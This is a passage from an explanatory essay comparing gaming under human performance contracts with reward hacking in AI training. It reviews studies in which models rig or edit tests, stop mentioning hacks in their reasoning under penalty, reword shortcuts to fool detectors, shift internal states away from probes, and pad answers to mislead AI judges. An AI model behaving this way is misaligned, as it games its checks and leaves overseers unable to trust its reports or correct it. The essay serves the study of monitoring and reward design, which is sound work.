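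This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the scoring did not cover the reasoning, hacking-related words stayed about as common throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in its reasoning. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since a model may learn to hack more during training whether or not anyone penalises its reasoning.

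In a contract, we would call this metric manipulation. Written reasoning is a record of how the agent worked, and the model could avoid the penalty by changing the record without changing the work, much as clinicians in Maine could change their forms. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Suppose a shortcut passes the tests 90 percent of the time and honest work passes 30 percent of the time, with a reward of 1 for passing and a penalty of 0.7 for mentioning a shortcut. Honest work then averages 0.3, a shortcut the model mentions averages 0.2, and a shortcut it doesn't mention averages 0.9, the highest of the three.

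| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.2 |
| Works honestly | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 |

The penalty is large enough to make honest work score better than a shortcut the model openly discusses. But it applies only to what the model writes, so training will favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it as soon as the model happens to do so. A larger penalty would not change this.

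### Attempts and successful exploits

A monitor that checks conduct has to learn to recognise misconduct, usually from labelled examples. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether those examples should include every attempt to cheat or only the successful ones.

The dataset contains 173,561 records of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, working on competition programming problems. The model had up to three tries at each problem and saw the results of the visible tests after each one. It could edit those tests in only one of the experiment's two versions. A second AI model judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as an altered test or a hard-coded answer. An attempt counted as a successful exploit only if it also passed the visible tests and failed a hidden set.

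Most of the detectors Jiang and colleagues tested were *probes*, small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. Others used only the finished files. For each detector, the researchers measured how often it gave a higher suspicion score to a cheating attempt than to an honest one at the same problem. A perfect detector scores 1 on this measure and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows results for problems where the model could edit the tests.

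| What the detector reads | Trained on attempts, tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on successes | Trained on successes, tested on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states, simple probe | 0.962 | 0.987 | 0.303 |
| Internal states, probe that picks out the most suspicious words | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.650 |
| Structure and values in the finished files | 0.991 | 0.833 | 0.246 |
| Words in the finished files | 0.946 | 0.789 | 0.331 |

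Detectors trained on successful exploits were fairly good at recognising other successful exploits, but most did worse than guessing at recognising attempted ones. A detector with a score of 0.303 usually rated the honest attempt as more suspicious than the dishonest one.

The labels probably explain much of this. Suppose an agent deletes a test that its program fails, but the program also fails another test that the agent left alone. Because the cheating failed, a detector trained to flag successful cheating gets this record as an example of innocent behaviour. Of the 11,003 attempts to cheat in this part of the training data, 294 succeeded, so the other 97 percent carried the same label as honest work. A detector could therefore learn to treat tampering with tests as a sign of innocence.

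Where the model could not edit the tests, about 79 percent of attempted exploits succeeded, and the choice of label mattered much less. Success is therefore a usable proxy for misconduct when most exploits work, but a very poor one when most fail. A developer would want to penalise failed exploits too, because an agent that keeps trying them may eventually find one that works. The success figures are also less certain than the attempt figures, because three problems produced 80 percent of the successful exploits in the editable part of the test data.

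The best detector combined internal states with features of the finished files. It caught 99 percent of shortcuts while flagging 1 percent of honest attempts. However, Jiang and colleagues had told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary" so that it would take shortcuts often enough to study. With a neutral instruction, in the version with locked tests, the rate of shortcuts fell to about 1 percent. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would include 100 shortcuts and 9,900 honest attempts. The detector would flag 99 of each, so half of all penalties would fall on honest work.

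### How large the penalty has to be

Jiang and colleagues then used a probe's score, which runs from 0 to 1, as the penalty during training. The reward for passing the visible tests was 1. The table shows results from one of their training set-ups.

| Penalty weight λ | Reward for a fully detected shortcut that passes | Shortcuts as a share of passes | Honest passes as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
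| 0 | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

An honest attempt that fails earns about 0. With λ at 0.5, a shortcut earns more than that even when the probe is certain it is a shortcut, so the penalty had almost no effect. Once the penalty exceeded the reward for passing, cheating nearly disappeared and honest passes more than tripled, though some of those passing programs were incorrect. In the set-ups with strong penalties, 16 to 17 percent of attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests, compared with 3 to 6 percent without a penalty.

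The evidence used for the penalty also mattered. When Jiang and colleagues based the penalty on a detector that read only the words in the files, the model learned to reword its shortcuts. The detector's score on passing attempts fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and shortcuts returned to 46 percent of passes. A probe not used in training still flagged 96 percent of those shortcuts. With a penalty based on the structure of the files and the values in them, shortcuts were at 1.2 percent of passes over the same period. A model can change its wording more easily than it can rig a test without leaving a trace in the test file.

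These results come from one small model and at most 360 rounds of training, and nobody tried to design an attack on the probe.

### What to do with a flagged attempt

Wong and colleagues obtained much worse results with penalties. They trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could override the tests, and repeated each experiment ten times with the problems in a different order. The model wrote no reasoning, so the monitors were a probe and an AI judge that read the answer. With a simple penalty from either monitor, the model still ended up hacking in most runs. Its honest performance finished slightly below its starting level with the probe and slightly above it with the judge. Both results were well below what training achieved when the loophole was closed.

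Both monitors had been accurate before training. To find out why that did not help, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that were given the correct answers but sometimes reported wrong ones at random. Artificial monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did as well as the real ones or better, even where the real ones were more accurate to begin with. A real monitor makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, so the model learns to exploit them during training, which it cannot do when the mistakes are random.

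Random mistakes still limit what a monitor can do. In this experiment a program earned 0.5 for running and 3 for passing the tests, and a flag cost 3. With a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time, and honest work that succeeds 35 percent of the time, the average rewards are

hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest work: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

With a for the monitor's accuracy and s for the honest success rate, honest work pays better when

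a > 1 − s / 2.

At a 35 percent success rate, the monitor has to be right at least 82.5 percent of the time, and at a 5 percent success rate, at least 97.5 percent. This fits their finding that, without a monitor, the model learned to hack in all ten runs on hard problems but in only six of ten on easier ones. A developer can therefore reduce hacking by including problems the model can solve honestly, but will eventually want to train on the hard ones.

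Wong and colleagues compared three responses to a suspicious attempt: a fixed penalty, a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, and leaving the attempt out of training. An invented example shows why leaving it out might teach less evasion. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Five are hacks that pass the tests, and the monitor flags four of them. Of the three honest attempts, one passes and two fail. A pass adds 1 to the reward and a flag subtracts 1.

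| Attempts | Weight in training with a penalty | Weight if flagged attempts are left out |
|---|---|---|
| Four flagged hacks | −0.25 each | none |
| One hack that the monitor missed | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| One honest pass | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Two honest failures | −0.25 each | −0.5 each |

Penalising flagged attempts trains the model away from the hacks that the monitor caught and towards the one it missed, which teaches the model how they differ. If the developer leaves the flagged attempts out of training instead, the model no longer learns from that comparison, but the missed hack still gets as much reward as honest work.

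The experiments with the probe followed this pattern. When Wong and colleagues penalised flagged attempts, the model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes, and later its internal states shifted so that the probe no longer detected hacking. When they left flagged attempts out of training instead, the states did not shift, but some runs still learned to hack in ways the probe had always missed. With the AI judge, leaving out flagged attempts brought no benefit.

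Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, while small or infrequent ones did not reduce it at all. But with a proportional penalty at twice the value of a correct answer, 40 percent of runs broke down. In those runs, the model gave only wrong answers and its internal states shifted to get a favourable score from the probe, which had become the main way to earn reward.

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other tasks, using more sensitive monitors, a more capable judge and easier problems. On medical questions, the improved judge reduced the model's tendency to agree with patients' wrong guesses to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, with no loss of performance. It also stopped the model from padding short biographies with invented facts. The improved probe helped only slightly with the biographies. It had detected 68 percent of the hacks in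 its own training data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged as the model learned. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method in any of their experiments eliminated hacking without reducing performance.

The two groups trained their probes on different material, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Jiang and colleagues used records of the same model cheating on the same kind of problem, while Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three of their own runs and then repeated those runs with the probe, none of the repeats ended in hacking. The same probe also suppressed hacking in new runs, but the model's internal states shifted away from the probe. A developer could rarely afford to train a large model once just to build a probe for the second attempt.

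### Whether to score the reasoning

Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why. A developer who leaves the reasoning unscored can read it to find out which tests the model is exploiting, and repair them. The developer can also use it to check whether a penalty on conduct is working or has only taught the model to avoid detection. Even after the accidental penalty, the model in Google's run mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so a developer who read it could have learned about many of them.

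A drawback of this policy is that the developer may watch a model plan to cheat and do nothing to discourage it until someone has repaired the task. The policy also may not keep the reasoning informative. Wong and colleagues cite a finding by Drori and others that penalising only a model's output can make its reasoning less revealing too. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. Some reasoning may never be written down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique to work outside the usual step-by-step thinking.

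Penalising conduct can be justified because repairs come too late for hacks that training has already reinforced, and because strong penalties can work, as they did for Jiang and colleagues. Any penalty should rest on evidence that the agent can alter only by changing what it does. The best such evidence is a log that the agent cannot edit, much like laboratories' own records of blood tests in English general practice. The contents of files the agent has changed are also fairly good evidence.

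Internal states are harder to classify because a model cannot edit them as it edits a sentence, yet Wong and colleagues found that ordinary penalties are enough to shift them. They worry that these shifts could also break other tools for studying what happens inside a model, without visibly changing its answers. A developer who penalises a model based on a probe may therefore lose the use of those tools as well as the probe.

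A developer can combine the two policies by penalising conduct based on logs and files, and reading the reasoning without scoring it. The unscored evidence must differ enough from the scored evidence to serve as a check. When Wong and colleagues' model learned to fool one AI judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30 to 34 percent. So a second judge that reads the same answers is likely to miss many of the same hacks.

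## What carries over from contractors to AI agents

The table compares the contracts with the experiments on AI systems.

| Case | What earned money or reward | Gaming found | Did real results improve? | What limited the gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US job training (JTPA) | Jobs and wages at exit or 13 weeks later | Holding files open, modest skimming | Perhaps, in states with stronger incentives | Little of the award reached staff, and some favoured the neediest |
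| Dutch placement contracts | Placement in a job | Selection and signs of parking among disabled clients | More placements, but only in shorter jobs | Providers bid for groups, not individuals |
| French private counselling | Enrolment, then lasting work | Possibly less help for employable clients | Yes, but at a higher cost than the public programme | A large fee for every enrolment |
| UK Work Programme | Lasting work, with fees set by benefit | Parking | Yes for long-term jobseekers, unknown for disabled clients | Random assignment, which prevented skimming |
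| Maine clinics | Clinicians' reports of recovery | Misreporting, fewer severe cases | Unclear | Weaker incentives in a later version |
| Troubled Families | Meeting a target once | Claiming during good spells | Not detectably, on the results that earned money | Very little |
| Utah preschool bond | Flagged children staying out of special education | None shown, but an inflated baseline | Unknown | Nothing corrected the baseline |
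| English general practice (QOF) | Mostly recorded actions | Blood pressure readings clustering at the target | Briefly, and care fell when payment stopped | Checks against patient records |
| Karnataka maternity care | Recommended actions, or health outcomes | Less newborn advice under the outcome contract | Severe bleeding fell under both contracts | Interviews with mothers |
| Coding agents | Passing tests | Rigged tests, copied answers | Yes, but by less than the scores suggest | Repairs to the tests |
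| Models scored step by step | A grader's opinion of each step | Empty or padded solutions | Yes, when the final answer also counted | Tying step scores to the answer, or MONA |
| Models penalised for misconduct | Results minus a penalty | Concealed reasoning, disguised shortcuts | In some experiments | Evidence the model could not cheaply alter |

Contractors and models both tended to game whatever they could change most easily, such as a date, a form or the wording of an answer, whether they earned rewards for outcomes or for actions. The table is a poor guide to how common gaming is, because researchers often study contracts that already look suspicious, and AI researchers often build the loophole themselves.

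### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) is the best-known attempt to connect the two fields. A complete contract would state what the agent earns for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook side effects, careful engineering is expensive, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a reward that a system can learn from. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose and plan to revise the reward later, as the parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate.

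Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore treat a faulty reward as the normal case and ask how to design well despite it. One of their answers comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom. The designer of a self-driving car can easily reward a quick journey but not courtesy to other drivers, so it may be better to reward speed less strongly than possible.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argue that unwritten terms fill the gaps in human contracts. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover with the same contract would walk around it, because the law, the mover's reputation and guilt all add unwritten terms. They conclude that an AI system needs to be able to predict what a community would condemn, and to treat that condemnation as a penalty.

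Recent models are much better at recognising human norms than at acting on them. On METR's tasks, o3 could identify that a plan went against the user's intention, but it still cheated. This supports the argument that an AI system needs both abilities, so teaching a model to recognise norms will not be enough.

Law and custom also fill the gaps in human contracts less fully than the vase example suggests. They did not stop American training centres from choosing the day on which a client was counted, or British contractors from parking people, though the contractors avoided calling it that. Professional norms did restrain the caseworkers in Corpus Christi and the German church charity. Unwritten terms probably work best when the harm is visible and everyone agrees it is wrong. Anyone can see a broken vase, but a client who gets one phone call a month may not know that others get a weekly meeting.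 An AI system that followed norms as well as the average contractor would still do a good deal of gaming.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as a mathematical principal–agent problem and describes the 2018 paper as mostly a conceptual framework. That description is fair, since the 2018 paper does not predict how much gaming a given reward will cause.

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, also compare firms with learning systems. A firm that maximises profit under explicit laws tends to operate at the edge of what is legal, and an AI system that maximises reward under explicit rules will do the same. LaCroix and Bengio therefore favour broad principles, which people interpret case by case, over precise rules.

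A vague standard restrains a firm partly because the firm cannot bring thousands of trial cases to learn what a judge will accept, whereas a model in training can test its judge thousands of times. Many developers now score open-ended work with a *rubric*, a list of written criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that learn to satisfy a rubric's wording while violating its meaning, for example by writing long answers with little content to score well on completeness.

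### A model in which gaming is inevitable

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI and reach the stronger conclusion that any optimised agent will neglect the qualities its evaluator does not score.

In their model, a piece of work has N qualities and the evaluator scores only K of them. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide, and each quality improves with effort at a diminishing rate. The agent behaves as if each quality had this weight:

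scored quality: s × weight in the score + (1 − s) × true value

unscored quality: (1 − s) × true value.

Here s, between 0 and 1, is how much the score, rather than the principal's goal, drives the agent. The agent always gives the unscored qualities the least weight relative to their true value. Since total effort is fixed, it never gives them more effort than the principal would want and usually gives them less, so the work is worth less than it could be.

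The loss may be small. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. An even split gives a total of √50 + √50 = 14.1. If the evaluator scores only the first quality, with a weight of 1, and s is 0.5, the weights on the two qualities are 1 and 0.5. The agent then spends 80 units on the first and 20 on the second, for a total of 13.4, a loss of 5 percent. If s is 0.9, it spends 99 and 1, and the loss is 23 percent.

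Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, which is a quality's weight for the agent divided by its true value. For example, if human raters prefer pleasing answers to accurate ones, pleasantness has a high index and the model will flatter. A developer can often calculate a reward model's weights directly, which a ministry cannot do with a contractor's motives. The developer could therefore use the index before release to predict where to expect gaming. But the developer would still have to estimate s and the true values, and the experiments that would test the index are still proposals.

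The claim that gaming is inevitable depends on how the model represents evaluation. Wang and Huang argue that any score with fewer dimensions than the work itself must distort effort, including a single overall score. But in the example, the sum of the two qualities is a single number, and an agent that maximises it will split its effort evenly. The loss arises because the score gives one quality no weight. Real evaluators nearly always miss something, so some distortion is likely, but this is an observation about evaluators and doesn't follow from the model's axioms.

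Total effort is fixed in this model, so rewards can only misdirect the agent. The model therefore can't be used to determine when a flawed reward is worthwhile. In Gibbons's two-task example, a moderate bonus on a bad measure was worth paying because the agent would otherwise have done nothing. Similarly, training on flawed tests makes AI models more capable as well as more inclined to cheat.

A second proposition concerns agents that use tools. If every pair of tools can interact, ten tools create 55 things to check and 100 tools create 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of these things that the evaluator covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools.

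That conclusion depends on the loss growing as coverage falls, which their first proposition does not show. Their formulas can give the opposite result. If the example has 100 equally valuable qualities instead of two, and the evaluator still scores only one, the loss falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, because the score draws extra effort to only one quality in a hundred. The loss would rise if the score drew enough additional effort as the number of qualities grew, but we cannot tell whether it does by counting tools. A single check, such as a rule that stops the agent from writing to any file outside its own folder, can also cover many tools.

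Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent will spend part of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. Greater capability could then make the agent less useful to the principal. This is a conjecture because their proof is incomplete.

There is some evidence for the mechanism, but none for a threshold at high capability. The small model that Wong and colleagues trained against an AI judge learned to add an explanation after its code. It did this in 29 percent of its hacks, compared with 5 percent without a judge, and the judge was slightly less likely to catch those hacks. Training can therefore teach even a weak model to mislead its evaluator, without the model weighing the pros and cons as it would under the conjecture.

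### Differences between contractors and trained models

One of the main arguments against paying contractors for outcomes is that they want compensation for bearing risk. A model has no income to protect, so it needs no such compensation. This favours outcome rewards for models, although luck still makes training slower and noisier.

A contractor can also refuse work. If no one bids for a contract, the ministry learns that its target is unrealistic. But a model attempts whatever task the developer gives it, and if honest work cannot pass the tests, it can earn reward only by gaming them. This is a reason against using outcome rewards for tasks far beyond a model's ability. A developer could give some credit for an honest report of failure, though the model might then give up too readily.

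A flawed reward can do more lasting damage in training than in a contract. Pay mostly changes what a contractor finds profitable, so a caseworker who holds files open to meet a target has no reason to do so once the target is gone. Rewards in training change the model itself, so cheating can carry over to tasks that offer no reward, as with o3, or spread to other misconduct, as in Anthropic's experiment.

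But a developer can shape a model's motives in ways that a ministry cannot shape a contractor's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people bring their own goals to a contract, whereas a designer sets an AI system's goal, so in principle the system's goal need not conflict with the designer's. The two goals conflict when the reward departs from what the designer wanted. Inoculation prompting, which reduced the wider misconduct in Anthropic's experiment, has no obvious equivalent in employment services.

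Training an AI agent also involves far more trials. American job-training centres adapted to new rules over months and years, while a model can make millions of attempts, so it is likely to find even a rare trick. The same speed helps the developer, who can plant tasks that can be passed only by cheating. Unlike the Department of Labor, which could not repeat 1987 under a different rule, the developer can also discard a model that has learned to cheat and train again from an earlier copy. Whether the extra trials help or harm therefore depends on how much of this checking the developer does.

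Many caseworkers and doctors wanted to help people, whatever the contract paid. A model's closest equivalent to that motive comes from the human writing it learned from and from safety training, and training on a flawed reward may weaken it. People almost never cheated on METR's tasks as the models did, so evidence from contractors may understate how much a model will game a similar measure. It is harder to tell whether the evidence on parking, the neglect of clients who are hardest to help, overstates or understates the risk with models, because models neglect hard problems for a different reason.

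Contractors usually know their clients better than the government does, but an auditor who finds a false form can understand what is wrong with it. A capable AI agent may exploit a flaw that its overseers would not recognise. This risk makes outcome rewards less reliable, and also step-by-step approval when the overseer cannot understand the step. It strengthens the case for restricting which systems an agent can reach.

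### Adjusting for difficulty and comparing with a baseline

Governments have tested difficulty adjustments fairly thoroughly in their contracts. The adjustments changed whom American centres enrolled, but skimming continued within each group. Britain based its fees on a poor measure of difficulty. In AI training, researchers have tested giving hard problems extra weight, mostly in mathematics, and found modest gains in the range of problems a model can solve.

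Wong and colleagues found more hacking on hard problems than on easier ones, so a developer may need to strengthen the tests on hard problems before giving those problems more weight.

Without a baseline for comparison, governments paid for jobs and recoveries that would have happened anyway. Common training methods already include a baseline, the average score for the same problem, so they do not reinforce a model for solving problems it always solves. But this baseline does not prevent cheating, because training reinforces a trick that beats the average just as it reinforces honest work.

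### Thresholds and delayed payment

Thresholds caused trouble in several contracts. American centres timed their paperwork around them, and English doctors earned nothing for treating patients beyond the upper limit. The usual remedy is to pay for each improvement. The AI counterpart is partial credit, for example for each test a program passes. A model does not stop at a threshold to save effort, but partial credit still helps because it gives the model something to learn from when every attempt at the whole task fails. Experiments with milestones found that partial credit can improve results, but did not test whether it reduces hacking. It could increase hacking by adding more things to exploit, as happened with the boat in the racing game.

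Delayed payment has a mixed record. British contractors collected most of the payments for keeping clients in work, but in the United States the 13-week measures usually predicted lasting gains less well than measures taken when clients left the program. In AI training, a developer could check whether a repaired program still works a month later, which would catch some superficial repairs.

But delay might also backfire. When later rewards count towards earlier actions, an agent can learn exploits that take several steps, such as blocking the camera in the MONA experiments. A longer delay usually makes quick fixes less profitable for a contractor, but it also gives an AI agent more time to tamper with the measurement. The safest version would use a later check that the agent cannot influence, which the MONA experiments did not test.

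### Audits

Independent checks protected the results in Karnataka, and researchers in Maine had to look for misreporting because the state relied on clinicians' own forms. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related point about AI training. If a flawed checker accepts wrong answers, the training record looks the same as it would if those answers were right, so no monitor that relies on that record alone can detect the errors, however long the record is. An AI judge that reads the answers may do better, but only by using outside knowledge of what is correct. When Moya and colleagues audited some of a language model's accepted answers and used the results to correct its training, wrong answers became less common and right ones more common.

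Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested how to use a limited number of audits. They trained a small model on the programming problems from Wong and colleagues' study, starting when about a quarter of its attempts were hacks. The audits used a stronger set of tests and could cover a third of the attempts that passed. A pass earned a reward of 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a hack that the audit caught −2.5.

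Random audits of single attempts did not work. Late in training, 46 to 56 percent of attempts were hacks. The average reward for a hack shows why:

⅔ × 3.5 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = 1.5.

This is still well above the 0.5 for an honest failure. To make hacking worse than failing, the reward for a caught hack would have to be below −5.5. In a second set of tasks, Li and colleagues tried random audits with a correspondingly larger penalty. Hacking fell, but the model was 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than with better-targeted audits, because a few very large penalties made training erratic.

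Auditing the problems with the fewest passing attempts first worked better. On the programming problems, it brought hacking close to zero within about ten rounds in all three runs, with about half as many audits. Training compares attempts at the same problem, so it reinforces a hack most when few other attempts pass, and catching hacks on those problems helps most.

The size of the penalty also mattered. When caught hacks earned only the failure score, targeted audits worked no better than random ones. Suppose four of 16 attempts are hacks that score 3.5 each, and the other 12 are honest failures that score 0.5 each. Before the audit, the average is 1.25, so each hack scores 2.25 above it. If the developer lowers the score of each caught hack to 0.5, all 16 attempts score the same and the model learns nothing from them. If each caught hack gets −2.5 instead, the average is −0.25 and each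 hack scores 2.25 below it, so training discourages hacking as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the audit. A ministry that only takes back the fee for a false claim creates a similar problem, since the contractor loses nothing by trying.

These results depend on a stronger test that is itself reliable. Audits cannot catch an exploit that nobody, and no test, can recognise.

### Revising the measures

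JTPA's history suggests that officials should expect to revise any measure they tie payment to, and that a revision can make things worse, as dropping the cost measure did. AI developers constantly revise tests and rubrics, often after a model has exploited them. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's faults before training begins.

Developers have an advantage here because they can retrain a model that learned the old trick, whereas a contractor remembers it. But OpenAI and the Qwen developers found that such repairs do not always last.

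### Keeping the criteria uncertain

A principal can also hide which parts of the work will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study a whole subject if they didn't know what the examiners would ask. For the same reason, Bevan and Hood proposed in 2004 making the NHS's hospital assessments more random.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this should help. In their model an agent does two tasks and knows which one is easier. The principal does not know, and wants a balance of both. If the agent knows how much each task pays, no menu of simple contracts can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks. The principal can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task earns the money. An agent who dislikes risk will then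 do some of each. In the simplest version,

effort on the easier task − effort on the harder task = ln(c) / (r × b),

where c is how many times as costly the harder task is, r is the agent's dislike of risk and b is the pay per unit of the chosen task. If c is 1.5 and b is 1, an agent with r = 2 puts 0.28 into the easier task and 0.08 into the harder one. With r = 8, the split is 0.19 and 0.14. An agent indifferent to risk puts everything into the easier task, because average pay is the same for both. The principal also has to compensate the agent for the added risk, so uncertainty is only worthwhile when balance matters enough.

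Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward without penalising risk, so the theory gives no reason to expect a benefit in AI training. But Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found one in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a weaker AI judge to apply a rubric. In each round, the reward left out a random selection of the criteria. A stronger judge not used in training checked the models on other sets of questions.

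With the full rubric, the weaker judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions kept rising, reaching 72 percent, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 percent and then fell. Dropping about half the rubric's criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science.

Random dropping does not change which answers score best on average, so Yang and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from noise. Their intuition, which is not an established explanation, is that the reward varies more for an answer that scores well because of one criterion than for an answer that is better in many ways. If they are right, the remedy works for a different reason in AI training than in contracts.

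Dropping criteria also has limits. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without dropping. On medical questions, dropping 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, though each condition had only one training run. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it put more pressure on the criteria the model was learning to game. Dropping worked better when Yang and colleagues dropped similar criteria together, since a near-copy of a dropped criterion can otherwise keep rewarding the same trick.
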